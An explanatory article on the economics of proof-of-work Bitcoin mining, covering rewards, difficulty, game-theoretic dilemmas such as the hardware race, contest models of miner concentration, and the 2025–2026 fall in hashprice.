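# The miners' dilemma: participation, pools and free riding in proof-of-work networks

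## How proof-of-work mining pays, and what free riding means

Bitcoin and other proof-of-work networks pay strangers to use computing power to maintain a shared record of payments. These people and firms are called miners. Each miner decides how many machines to buy, when to run them and whether to do the whole job, and no authority can overrule those decisions. The question is why choices that are sensible for each miner can leave all miners, or everyone who uses the network, worse off than other choices would have.

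The miners' dilemma is named after a narrow case. In *The Miner's Dilemma*, Eyal (2014) analysed two groups of miners that can each gain by sabotaging the other, but both earn less if both do it. Similar conflicts can arise over buying hardware or checking other miners' work, for instance. Telling these conflicts apart takes some knowledge of how mining pays and a few ideas from game theory.

### Blocks, hashes and difficulty

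A digital coin is only data, so its owner could try to send the same coin to two sellers. Banks prevent this "double-spending" by keeping the accounts. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper behind the currency, Nakamoto proposed a system without a bank, in which everyone sees all transactions and accepts one order in which they happened. Miners produce that order by gathering pending transactions into blocks of perhaps one or two thousand and attaching each new block to the one before it.

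Adding a block takes luck, and a miner with more machines can make more attempts. A hash function turns any piece of data into a number that looks random. Bitcoin's function, SHA-256, yields numbers from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The miner applies it to the block's header, a short summary that includes the hash of the previous block and a number the miner can choose freely. If the result is below a threshold called the target, the block is valid. Otherwise the miner changes the chosen number and tries again. *Block Chain*, a chapter of the Bitcoin developer guide, gives the example of a target of 2²⁵⁵, at which half of all attempts would succeed on average. The real target is far lower. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) cites a block from January 2024 whose hash starts with 19 zeros in base 16, which happens about once in 75 billion trillion attempts. Checking such a block takes almost no work.

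Each header contains the previous block's hash, so the blocks form a chain. Altering an old transaction changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next block. A forger must repeat the search for the altered block and every block after it.

The total number of guesses per second, the hashrate, rises and falls as miners come and go. Without a correction, blocks would arrive faster whenever machines joined. Bitcoin's software therefore resets the difficulty of the search after every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks at one block per ten minutes:

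new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ days the last 2,016 blocks took)

A single reset can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) documents an ordinary case. The 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November 2026 took only 13.0 days, or one every 9 minutes and 18 seconds, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%, from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion. After the reset, the same machine would find 7.08% fewer blocks on average over the same period. The reset two weeks earlier had lowered the difficulty by 9.13%, after blocks had arrived more slowly than planned.

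### What a miner earns

Whoever finds a block receives the block reward, which consists of a subsidy of newly issued coins and the fees that users attach to their transactions. The subsidy began at 50 bitcoins per block, halves roughly every four years, and has been 3.125 since April 2024. Fees are small at present. In those same 13 days, miners collected 38.69 bitcoins in fees and 6,300 in subsidy.

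How much of this an individual miner can expect follows from the way the difficulty works. At difficulty *D*, according to *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (2011), each guess produces a valid block with probability 1/(2³² × *D*). A miner with hashrate *h* thus finds *h*/(2³² × *D*) blocks per second on average, and all miners together, with total hashrate *H*, find *H*/(2³² × *D*). The adjustment moves *D* until the second figure equals one block per 600 seconds, which makes *D* equal to 600 × *H*/2³². With that value in the first expression, the 2³² cancels and the miner finds *h*/(600 × *H*) blocks per second. Over a day of 144 ten-minute intervals, with a block reward of *B*:

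expected revenue per day = (*h* ÷ *H*) × 144 × *B*

A miner's expected revenue is its share of total hashrate multiplied by the total reward to all miners. That total, about 450 bitcoins a day in subsidy, does not depend on how many machines anyone runs. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) bases its analysis on a nearly fixed stream of rewards and a chance of winning proportional to hashrate.

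Suppose the whole network runs at 1,000 EH/s (one EH/s is 10¹⁸ guesses per second, and the actual figure in late November 2026 was about 1,039). A miner with 10 EH/s has 1% of the total and expects 4.5 bitcoins a day. If this miner alone doubles to 20 EH/s, its share becomes 20/1,010 and it expects about 8.91 bitcoins. The network's total revenue stays at 450 bitcoins a day, so the extra 4.41 come entirely from the other miners, whose revenue falls from 445.5 to 441.09. If every miner doubles, the first miner is back at 1% and 4.5 bitcoins, but has twice as many machines to power.

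The total is fixed in bitcoins, but miners pay for electricity in dollars or other ordinary money, and the price of a bitcoin fell from about $81,000 to about $60,000 in the four weeks to 27 November 2026. Fees also vary, and the total stays steady only once the difficulty has caught up. During the 13-day stretch, miners found 154.9 blocks a day and so earned about 484 bitcoins a day in subsidy, where the schedule called for 450. *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020) assumes that difficulty adjusts continuously, and acknowledges that the real delay creates short-term frictions. An expanding network pays out somewhat more over a few weeks, but over a year the effect is slight unless hashrate keeps climbing.

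Miners usually track their income using the hashprice, the expected daily revenue per unit of hashrate. After the November adjustment, it was roughly $26 for 1 PH/s, or 10¹⁵ guesses per second. This is a long-run average, since a miner of this size mining alone would expect to wait almost twenty years to find a block. Most miners therefore join pools, groups that search together and divide the rewards according to work done.

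A network could in principle pay by another rule. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked what is special about the proportional one. They looked at a single block and at miners who care only about their average reward, and listed properties a designer might want:

- no miner pays in, and the rule hands out the whole reward;
- the rule ignores miners' names and looks only at their hashrate;
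- nobody gains by posing as several smaller miners;
- miners cannot all gain by merging and dividing the proceeds in proportion to their hashrate.

Only the proportional rule has all of these properties. Paying by the square of hashrate, for example, lets miners gain by merging. Two miners of size 1 facing one miner of size 2 would together get a third of the reward, but half if they merged. Paying by the square root lets a miner gain by posing as several. Two miners of size 4 would each get half the reward, but if one posed as four miners of size 1, it would get two thirds. So the feature that makes one miner's gain another's loss is hard to remove without opening another loophole.

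### Why a majority can rewrite recent history

Two miners sometimes find competing blocks at almost the same moment, and the chain splits. Under Nakamoto's rule, miners work on the longest chain, meaning the one that took the most computing work to build. One branch soon pulls ahead, miners abandon the shorter one, and anyone who found a block on it gets nothing for that block.

An attacker can exploit the same rule. The attacker pays a merchant and, while waiting for the goods, secretly builds a branch in which the money goes back to the attacker. If the secret branch overtakes the public one, every miner who follows the rule switches to it, and the payment disappears. Let *q* be the attacker's fraction of hashrate and *p* = 1 − *q* everyone else's. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)ᶻ if *q* is smaller than *p*, and with certainty otherwise.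 An attacker with 30% of hashrate who is six blocks behind has a (3/7)⁶ chance of catching up, or about 0.6%.

The merchant does not know how far the secret branch has grown. Nakamoto allowed for this and calculated how many further blocks a merchant should wait for, after the one that contains the payment, to push the attacker's chance below 0.1%:

| Attacker's fraction of hashrate | Further blocks to wait for | Time at ten minutes a block |
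|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | just under 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | about 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | more than 2 days |

If an attacker has half of the hashrate or more, no waiting period makes a payment safe. Even then, the attacker cannot create coins at will or spend other people's, because other participants reject invalid transactions. Older payments also take more work to undo. But a majority can reverse its own recent payments, and Eyal points out that it can also ignore all blocks that other miners find. Rewards would then no longer be proportional to hashrate, and a miner with 51% could collect all of them.

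Nakamoto expected that a greedy attacker with most of the computing power would rather earn new coins by the rules than ruin the currency in which it holds its own wealth. Budish finds this deterrent strong if an attack would make the attacker's specialised machines worthless, and weak if they would keep their value.

### Games in which sensible choices go wrong

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A strategy is dominant when it is best for a player whatever the others do. Neither driver has a dominant strategy, because each one's best choice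 depends on the other's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant strategy, but when all follow it, all end up worse off than if none had. The best-known version concerns two arrested robbers who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an everyday example with the same structure. Rose has a red cap and Bill has a blue one, and each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each must either give their cap to the other or keep it. The first number in each cell is Rose's payoff, and the second is Bill's.

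| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill gives, Rose gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Bill keeps, she gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is therefore her dominant strategy, and Bill's too, so both keep and get 1 each, though each would have got 2 if both had given. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever exploiting a cooperator (3) beats mutual cooperation (2), which beats mutual refusal (1), which beats being the only one to cooperate (0).

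Two players who would both refuse to give in a single meeting may cooperate if they meet repeatedly, with fresh caps each time. Suppose each gives until the other once keeps, and then never gives again. A player who keeps gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 2 each time, and so gains 1 once but loses 1 in every later round. If the probability of another round is always at least one half, the players can expect at least one later round on average, and giving pays at least as well as keeping. The strategy is then an equilibrium.

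With more than two players, the same conflict often concerns a public good, which is something its suppliers cannot exclude anyone from and one person's enjoyment does not use up. Street lighting is a standard example. Suppose ten households share a street, a lamp costs 10, and each lamp is worth 3 to every household. A lamp is worth 30 to the street, so it is worth buying, but a household that buys one alone loses 7. If all ten households buy a lamp, each comes out 20 ahead. If one refuses, it comes out 27 ahead and the other nine come out 17 ahead. The household that refuses is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay to produce without paying one's share. If every household reasons this way, no one buys a lamp and there is no benefit to free ride on. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the same encyclopedia, treats both outcomes, where some households free ride and where no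 one pays, as forms of one problem.

The entry also notes that a free rider problem need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If the example is changed so that the first lamp is worth 12 to each household and every later lamp 3, a household on a dark street gains 2 by paying for a lamp alone, so refusing to pay is no longer dominant. But once one lamp is up, nobody wants to pay for a second, and every household would rather that a neighbour had bought the first.

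A commons differs from a public good in that one person's use leaves less for others. Suppose ten families graze cattle on a shared pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 100 but does 150 worth of damage to the grass, which the families bear equally at 15 each, so the owner comes out 85 ahead. If every family adds a cow, each gains 100 but loses 150, leaving it 50 worse off. The tragedy of the commons is this process continuing until the pasture is bare.

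In the pasture example, the nine other families lose 135 because of a decision they had no part in. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's choice imposes on others and that the chooser does not count. The miner who doubled from 10 to 20 EH/s also imposed an externality by reducing the other miners' income by 4.41 bitcoins a day, although the miner gained exactly that amount, before the cost of the machines and power. Externalities can also affect people outside the game. Budish cites estimates that Bitcoin mining consumed between 0.3% and 0.8% of the world's electricity, and the resulting pollution affects people who have never owned a bitcoin.

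That last case matters for the definition of a collective-action problem, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma, free riding and the commons. In these problems, every member of a group would do better if all of them acted in a certain way than if none did, but their conflicting interests stand in the way. Whether a situation qualifies depends on who counts as the group. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, climate change is a free rider problem for nations that last for centuries, because each ends up worse off than if all had cut their emissions. It may not be one for the people now alive, since the old and the rich can leave most of the harm to later generations.

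## The hardware race: how much each miner invests

Bitcoin's miners faced a collective-action problem before the network was a year old. In 2009 people mined with the main processor (CPU) of an ordinary computer, so most had similar machines. A graphics card (GPU) could make guesses much faster because it does many simple calculations at once. In a forum thread that the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *BitcoinTalk* archive dates to 9 December 2009, Nakamoto asked miners to hold off using GPUs.

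In the post *Re: A few suggestions*, Nakamoto explained why miners as a group had nothing to gain from a hardware race: "If everyone bought faster machines, they wouldn't get more coins than before." Nakamoto therefore proposed a "gentleman's agreement" to postpone the race for as long as possible, so that new users could compete on fairly equal terms using the computers they already had. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer, wrote in 2014 that the aim was to spread the coins as evenly as possible.

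A small example shows why the agreement was hard to keep. Two miners with equal machines compete for a reward worth 100, and each can spend 20 on a graphics card that makes it ten times as fast. If only one buys the card, that miner has 10/11 of the hashrate. Each cell lists the first miner's profit, then the second's.

| | Second miner waits | Second miner buys |
|---|---|---|
| **First miner waits** | 50, 50 | 9.1, 70.9 |
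| **First miner buys** | 70.9, 9.1 | 30, 30 |

Buying raises a miner's profit from 50 to 70.9 if the other miner waits, and from 9.1 to 30 if the other buys. Both therefore buy and earn 30 each instead of 50, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

### What happened to the agreement

The agreement lasted about five months, until May 2010, when Laszlo Hanyecz, a programmer better known for buying two pizzas with 10,000 bitcoins, published code for mining with a GPU. The code made his mining on a 2010 MacBook about ten times as fast, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Man Behind Bitcoin Pizza Day Is More Than a Meme*. Nakamoto emailed him that groups of GPUs would inevitably take all the new coins one day, but that there was no reason to hurry this, because free coins for anyone with a computer attracted new users. Hanyecz apologised and stopped advertising the code, but it was already public,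 and other users soon turned it into separate programs for Windows, Mac and Linux.

Other miners kept their methods to themselves. *How ArtForz changed the history of Bitcoin mining* (2014) describes a miner who purportedly had a private GPU farm running by mid-July 2010, before his first forum post. In *How to overthrow the GPU Oligarchs*, another user, chickenado, complained that a small elite with secret GPU code had taken over and that ordinary users had given up.

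Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing whoever breaks it, but miners were badly placed to do this. They could see the network's total hashrate, but not how much each rival ran or how many rivals there were. Anyone could join at any time without having agreed to anything. The only punishment available was to buy a graphics card too, which the agreement was meant to prevent.

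*The Bitcoin Cryptocurrency*, an early 2011 blog post by a miner called mrb, reports that the network's hashrate doubled every 27 days for 15 months, from about 10 million guesses per second in early 2010 to about 810 billion. GPUs were only part of the reason. During a tenfold jump in July 2010, the first exchanges opened, a popular technology site covered Bitcoin and one user put more than a thousand CPU cores to work. The price of a bitcoin also rose from $0.05 that July to about $0.90 in early 2011, which made the reward worth more. But all miners together were still scheduled to receive 7,200 bitcoins a day, the same as when the network was 81,000 times slower. In July 2011 a reader commented on the post that two weeks of mining at home with a graphics card had earned 1.5 bitcoins, and that the electricity had probably cost as much as they were worth.

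### From graphics cards to custom chips

*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) dates the first public GPU mining program to September 2010, a little after Hanyecz's code. Open-source designs for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure for a specific task, followed in June 2011. The first ASICs, chips designed only for mining, arrived in January 2013.

| Example | When this kind of hardware appeared | Price | Guesses per second |
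|---|---|---|---|
| Fast six-core CPU | 2009 | – | 33 million |
| AMD 7970 graphics card | 2010 | $450 | 675 million |
| Four-chip FPGA board | June 2011 | $1,060 | 860 million |
| Avalon, an early ASIC machine | January 2013 | $1,300 | 66 billion |
| Antminer S9, with 16-nanometre ASICs | mid-2015 | $2,100 | 13.5 trillion |

FPGAs made fewer guesses per dollar than the best graphics cards, but used as little as a fifth of the energy. ASICs beat both by so much that owners of the older machines eventually lost money by running them.

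ASICs were very profitable for the first buyers, but those profits could not last. The first Avalon earned about $210 a day when it arrived, according to mrb in *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race*, and at that rate would have paid for itself in just over six days. Princeton CITP's blog post *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware* estimated that about 300 Avalons would exceed the hashrate of the entire network. Avalon had already sold 300 and was about to sell 500 more. With all 800 running, each would earn a little over a quarter of what the first one did, unless the price of bitcoin rose. Miners still using graphics cards would see their earnings fall by the same proportion, even though they had bought no new hardware.

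The post also asked why anyone would sell such a machine instead of mining with it. One suggested answer was that Avalon's makers could raise money for manufacturing only by selling in advance. Another firm, Butterfly Labs, said that spreading its machines widely would make it harder for anyone to take control of the network. But three Chinese founders started ASICMiner in July 2012, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier. They planned to mine with their own chips on behalf of shareholders.

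Buyers also risked late delivery. Taylor calculated that if difficulty grows by 13.7% every two weeks, the average from Bitcoin's launch to 2017, a machine earns 56.7% of its lifetime bitcoins in the first three months and 24.6% in the next three. A machine that arrives three months late therefore misses more than half of the bitcoins it could have earned. Butterfly Labs took its first ASIC orders in June 2012, aimed to ship that autumn and needed nearly a year to clear the backlog. Large mining firms negotiated to receive the first batches.

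### The contest model

In the earlier example, each miner could buy one card or none. Real miners choose how much hashrate to run. Economists model that choice as a contest in which players spend money to win a larger share of a fixed prize. Gordon Tullock published the standard version of this model in 1980 in his work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture existing income.

Let *R* be the total reward in some period, *h*ᵢ the hashrate of miner *i*, *H* the total hashrate and *c*ᵢ what it costs miner *i* to run one unit of hashrate for that period. Then:

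profitᵢ = *R* × *h*ᵢ/*H* − *c*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

A miner should add hashrate until the last unit earns exactly what it costs. Each unit earns *R*/*H*, which is the hashprice. But an extra unit also raises *H* and so lowers the income of the miner's existing machines. A miner with 30% of the hashrate bears 30% of that loss, so an extra machine brings it only 70% of the hashprice. In general the miner stops when:

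(*R*/*H*) × (1 − *h*ᵢ/*H*) = *c*ᵢ

Suppose there are *n* miners with the same cost *c*. Each has 1/*n* of the hashrate in equilibrium, and putting that into the condition gives *H* = *R*(*n* − 1)/(*nc*). Each miner therefore runs:

*h* = *R*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*)

Together they spend *cH*, which is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the reward, and each earns a profit of *R*/*n*². The table applies these formulas to the subsidy of 450 bitcoins a day.

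| Miners | Fraction of reward spent | Each miner's revenue | Each miner's cost | Each miner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 225 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 45 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.5 | 4.455 | 0.045 |

Total spending on hardware rises with the number of miners because each new machine reduces what existing machines earn, and a smaller miner owns fewer of those machines. The buyer of a new machine bears half of that loss when there are two equal miners, but only 1% when there are a hundred.

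New miners have a reason to enter as long as there is profit left. Suppose that setting up costs the equivalent of half a bitcoin a day. Entry then stops at 30 miners, when each miner's profit before the setup cost is 450/30², or 0.5 bitcoins a day. Together they spend 435 bitcoins a day on mining and 15 on setup, which uses up the entire reward. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, point out that the reward is used up completely only if miners have the same costs. A miner with lower costs than its rivals can keep a profit.

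All the miners would earn more if they agreed to run less hashrate. If ten equal miners each halve their hashrate, each still has a tenth of the total and still receives 45 bitcoins. Each miner's costs fall to 20.25, so its profit rises from 4.5 to 24.75. But the agreement would be hard to keep. If the other nine stick to it, the tenth miner does best by running about five times its agreed hashrate, which raises its profit to 59.5 and cuts each of the others' profits to 11.6.

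The hardware race differs a little from the prisoner's dilemma, because no single amount of hashrate is best whatever the others do. If the others together already spend as much as the whole reward, a miner with the same costs does best to run no machines. The result is similar, though, since the miners as a group lose whatever the extra machines cost. This calculation leaves out what users gain from a network with more hashrate.

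### When some miners have lower costs

Electricity prices differ greatly from place to place, so miners' costs do too. The condition for equilibrium can be rearranged to give each active miner's fraction of the hashrate:

*h*ᵢ/*H* = 1 − *c*ᵢ/(*R*/*H*)

A miner takes part only if its cost *c*ᵢ is below the hashprice *R*/*H*, since otherwise its fraction would not be positive. Its fraction is larger the further its cost is below the hashprice. The hashprice in turn depends on which miners take part. The fractions of all *n* active miners must add up to 1, so *R*/*H* equals the sum of their costs divided by *n* − 1.

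Suppose the reward is 1 and four potential miners have costs of 4, 5, 6 and 12. If the first three mine, the hashprice is 15/2, or 7.5, and they have 46.7%, 33.3% and 20% of the hashrate. The fourth stays out because it would lose money at that hashprice. If it joined, the hashprice would be 27/3, or 9, still below its cost.

Small differences in cost lead to larger differences in hashrate and profit. The first miner's cost per unit of hashrate is 20% lower than the second's, but it has 40% more hashrate. Its profit is almost twice as large, since an active miner's profit equals the reward times the square of its fraction of the total hashrate. Together, the three miners spend about 63% of the reward, while three equal miners would spend 67%.

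Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, turned this into a simple rule. Each rival with lower costs counts for the percentage by which its costs are lower, and a miner takes part only if these percentages add up to less than 100. For the miner with a cost of 12, they are 67, 58 and 50, which add up to 175. Three rivals with costs 20% lower and five with costs 10% lower would also keep a miner out, since 3 × 20 + 5 × 10 = 110. It follows that if a miner takes part, any rival with costs 20% lower must have at least 20% of the network's hashrate.

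In one of their examples, an unlimited number of miners could enter, and none has costs more than twice the lowest. Only seven enter, and the two with the lowest costs have over two thirds of the hashrate. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining*, which treats miners as a large crowd, finds that having cheaper energy or better equipment than the others helps a miner become dominant.

Costs may also fall as a miner grows, since power and cooling are cheaper per machine in a large facility. Arnosti and Weinberg model this by paying miners in proportion to their investment raised to a power α, slightly above 1. Every miner that takes part must then have at least 1 − 1/α of the hashrate, even if all of them face identical costs. At most 21 miners can take part if α = 1.05, and at most 11 if α = 1.1. The limit is 100 miners even if a second machine costs 98.6% as much as the first.

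Economies of scale can also protect established miners from competitors with lower costs. In another example, where α is about 1.11 and ten equal miners are already active, an outsider whose costs are 9% lower than theirs gains nothing by entering. Without economies of scale, the outsider would have entered.

### Do new chips concentrate mining?

These models make it easy for efficient miners to grow. A miner that can run one machine for a given cost can run a million at the same cost each. Capponi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong assumption. Large miners buy electricity under wholesale agreements that cap how much they can use, and cheap power runs out. They therefore add a second cost, which rises with the square of the miner's hashrate:

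profitᵢ = *R* × *h*ᵢ/*H* − *c*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ − (γ/2) × *h*ᵢ²

A higher γ means a tighter limit. The rule for taking part stays the same, because the extra cost is close to zero for the first machine. But the hashprice is higher, since large miners cannot expand as much. In the example with costs of 4, 5, 6 and 12, setting γ to 150 makes the lowest-cost miner's last machine about twice as expensive to run as its first. The hashprice rises from 7.5 to about 12.9, so the fourth miner joins.

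| Miner's basic cost | No capacity limit | γ = 150 | γ = 150, reward doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46.7% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 32.1% | 30.0% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| 12 | 0% | 3.6% | 9.9% |

Without a limit, doubling the reward doubles everyone's hashrate and leaves each miner's share unchanged. With the limit, total hashrate rises by only two thirds and the smaller miners gain share. Capponi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Bitcoin's history, where hashrate grew less than in proportion to the reward. The pattern also fits reports from China that smaller, less efficient farms shut down or moved to other currencies after the subsidy halved in 2020.

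In the extended model, each miner can replace some or all of its machines with the newest hardware before the contest begins. The cost of upgrading rises steeply with how much a miner replaces at once, and it is higher for miners who start out less efficient. Even so, every active miner closes the same fraction of the gap between its old mining cost and that of the newest hardware, so the least efficient improve the most.

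Suppose the newest hardware has a cost of 3, every miner closes half the gap between its own cost and 3, and there are no capacity limits. The first three miners' costs fall from 4, 5 and 6 to 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and the fourth's falls from 12 to 7.5. The hashprice falls to 6, so the fourth miner still stays out. Among the other three, the smallest miner's share of the hashrate rises from 20% to 25%, and the largest miner's share falls from 46.7% to 41.7%. Total hashrate rises by a quarter.

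The new chips make mining less concentrated, but they reduce the miners' combined profit from 36.9% of the reward to 34.7%, because miners spend more of the reward competing when the contest is more even. The largest miner's profit drops by a fifth, while the smallest miner's rises by more than half. Capponi and colleagues prove that something similar can happen when capacity is limited. But if miners with limited capacity all start with equal costs, better hardware raises their combined profit.

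This result depends on small miners getting new machines as soon as large ones do, and two surveys by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by Capponi and colleagues, cast some doubt on that. In the 2017 survey, small and large miners differed most in how much they worried about raising the money to keep upgrading. In the 2018 survey, small miners said it was getting harder to obtain the latest hardware in time. The model allows for small miners paying more, but it assumes that everyone upgrades at the same time. Given how fast earnings declined in Taylor's figures, a large miner who received a new machine three months before small miners did would collect most of its lifetime earnings in that time. The finding that new chips help small miners is therefore more plausible in years when manufacturers have machines to spare.

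In a later version of their work, Arnosti and Weinberg let each miner produce mining hardware as well as use it. According to Capponi and colleagues, one miner then dominates production and supplies all the others, but the outcome of the contest between miners is the same as before. Capponi and colleagues treat manufacturing as a separate business, and note that Bitmain, one of the two largest makers, reported in 2018 that 95% of its revenue came from selling mining hardware.

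### Comparing the models with the evidence

Cost advantages in the contest model help explain why people stopped mining at home. Arnosti and Weinberg put the price of an Antminer S9 in 2018 at about $2,000, and a year's electricity to run it in an average American home at about the same. A firm that pays the same for the machine but a quarter as much for power has a first-year cost of $2,500 rather than $4,000, or 37.5% less. Three such firms are enough to keep the home miner out, because their cost advantages over the home miner add up to more than 100%.

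The model does less well at predicting how large the remaining miners are. Arnosti and Weinberg cite the 2017 Cambridge survey, which identified eleven large mining organisations that together had more than half of the world's hashrate. They take this concentration as support for the model, but these organisations had only about 5% each on average. In the basic contest, a miner with 5% of the hashrate has costs only 5% below the hashprice. Electricity prices differ by much more than that, so the basic model predicts a few very large miners.

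Capacity limits are a good explanation for the difference. The 2018 Cambridge survey found that miners commonly ran at full capacity, and that mining was less concentrated than people often claimed. Both surveys are old, though, and many mining organisations conceal their size. In 2018 the four largest pools found more than half of all blocks, but these more widely quoted pool figures don't measure how concentrated mining is, because a pool's operator does not own the machines that its members run.

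Concentration among miners also affects users. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (Levy, Weinberg and Zhou, 2025) adds a second stage to the contest, in which miners sell the space in their blocks. If users are willing to wait for any miner's block, miners have to compete for them. The largest miner's share then determines whether there is an equilibrium in which miners sell all the available space. The number of small miners does not matter in itself. A higher block reward does not change the price users pay in equilibrium, but it can make such an equilibrium possible. Users who need their transaction in the next block do not benefit from competition, since one miner decides what goes into it.

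Large miners also respond differently from small ones when a rival's costs rise. Capponi and colleagues show that a miner with less than half of the hashrate expands to fill the gap, while a miner with more than half cuts back. With weaker competition, the larger miner can keep its position for less. For example, if two miners have costs of 4 and 5, the cheaper one has 55.6% of the hashrate. If its rival's cost rises to 8, its share grows to 66.7%, although it runs 10% fewer machines.

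In the basic contest each miner makes a single choice. The versions with a second stage, for buying hardware or selling block space, do not follow miners over time either, so several features of real mining do not fit these models. The cost *c*ᵢ combines the price of a machine with the electricity it uses, but a miner pays for the machine once and cannot get most of that money back if the machine later loses its value. Capponi and colleagues cite research that found such fixed costs to be a significant part of the total. Once a miner owns a machine, only the running costs matter for whether to keep it on, so hashrate may not fall when the contest model predicts it should.

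Miners also care about risk, but the model assumes they maximise average profit. Pools remove much of the luck of finding blocks, and Cong, He and Li argue that this escalates the race, but no pool can protect its members from a fall in the price of bitcoin. In the 2017 survey, small miners named a sudden large price drop as their greatest concern, while large miners named competition. *Distributionally Robust Game for Proof-of-Work Blockchain Mining Under Resource Uncertainties* (Lan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different risk, uncertainty about how much computing power miners will have. In its simulations, miners who plan for this uncertainty do better than those who rely on a single estimate. But every miner in its model must commit a minimum amount, so it cannot show who would drop out.

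Finally, miners buy hardware in batches and often wait months for delivery. Someone who orders today has to guess what the difficulty will be when the machines arrive, without knowing how many others have ordered. If many miners order when the price of bitcoin is high, their machines may come online together after the price has fallen. The contest model rules out this mistake, because in a Nash equilibrium every miner correctly anticipates what the others will do.

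## Switching machines off: the fall in Bitcoin hashrate of 2025 and 2026

The price of a bitcoin peaked at $124,485 on 6 October 2025 and had fallen by 32% by 22 November, according to Harper and Farahani (2025) in *Hashprice At All Time Lows*. Difficulty kept rising until 29 October, when it reached a record 155.97 trillion, as one would expect if machines ordered before the price fell were still coming online.

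Over the next year, miners turned off a large part of the network, turned much of it back on, and then saw their revenue fall further than before.

| Date | Difficulty (trillions) | Hashprice ($ per PH/s per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of November 2025 | 155.97 | 44.67 |
| 22 November 2025 | 152.27 | 35.06 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 124.93 | low 30s |
| End of October 2026 | 148.36 | about 35 |
| 29 November 2026 | 145.09 | 25.93 |
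| 6 December 2026 | 145.09 | 19.04 |

The 2025 figures come from Harper and Farahani (2025), *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, published by Hashrate Index, a data site owned by the mining-services company Luxor. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) gives the difficulty for June and October 2026. The October hashprice is calculated from that difficulty and a bitcoin price of about $81,000. The last two hashprices, a daily settlement on 29 November and a momentary reading on 6 December, come from Belov (2026), *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*. Both were record lows at the time.

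Nobody can measure total hashrate directly, so analysts estimate it from the difficulty and the pace of blocks, and their figures differ. VanEck, an investment firm that holds bitcoin, put the 30-day average at a peak of 1,110 EH/s on 11 November 2025 and at 964 EH/s in mid-May 2026 (*Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck*, 2026). By late October, hashrate was close to 1,100 EH/s again, about 13% above its July level, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026).

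### When a machine pays for its power

Whether an owner should run a machine today depends on two sums:

daily revenue = hashprice × hashrate

daily power cost = power draw in kilowatts × 24 × price per kilowatt-hour

Belov calculates these for two Bitmain machines, using the hashprice on 6 December and an electricity price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

| | Antminer S21 XP | Antminer S19K Pro (older) |
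|---|---|---|
| Hashrate | 270 TH/s | 120 TH/s |
| Power draw | 3,645 W | 2,760 W |
| Daily revenue | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Daily power cost | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left over | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Highest power price it can bear | 5.9 cents | 3.5 cents |

The owner of an S19K Pro saves money by switching it off unless power costs less than 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the owner expects the price of bitcoin to recover, the $3.31 that would go on electricity buys more bitcoin on an exchange than the machine produces. These figures leave out pool fees, cooling and repairs, so the real break-even power prices are a little lower.

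Miners usually describe a machine by its efficiency, the energy it uses per trillion guesses (joules per terahash, or J/TH). The S21 XP uses 13.5 and the S19K Pro 23. A machine with an efficiency of *e* needs *e* kilowatts to run 1 PH/s, so it covers its power when:

hashprice > 24 × *e* × price per kWh

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the S21 XP is worth running when the hashprice is above $16.20, and the S19K Pro when it is above $27.60. The older S19K Pro still covered its electricity cost in mid-2026 but not on 29 November. Harper and Farahani calculate that, at the same electricity price, a hashprice of $35.06 rules out machines that use more than 29 J/TH, and a hashprice of $25 rules out those that use more than 21 J/TH.

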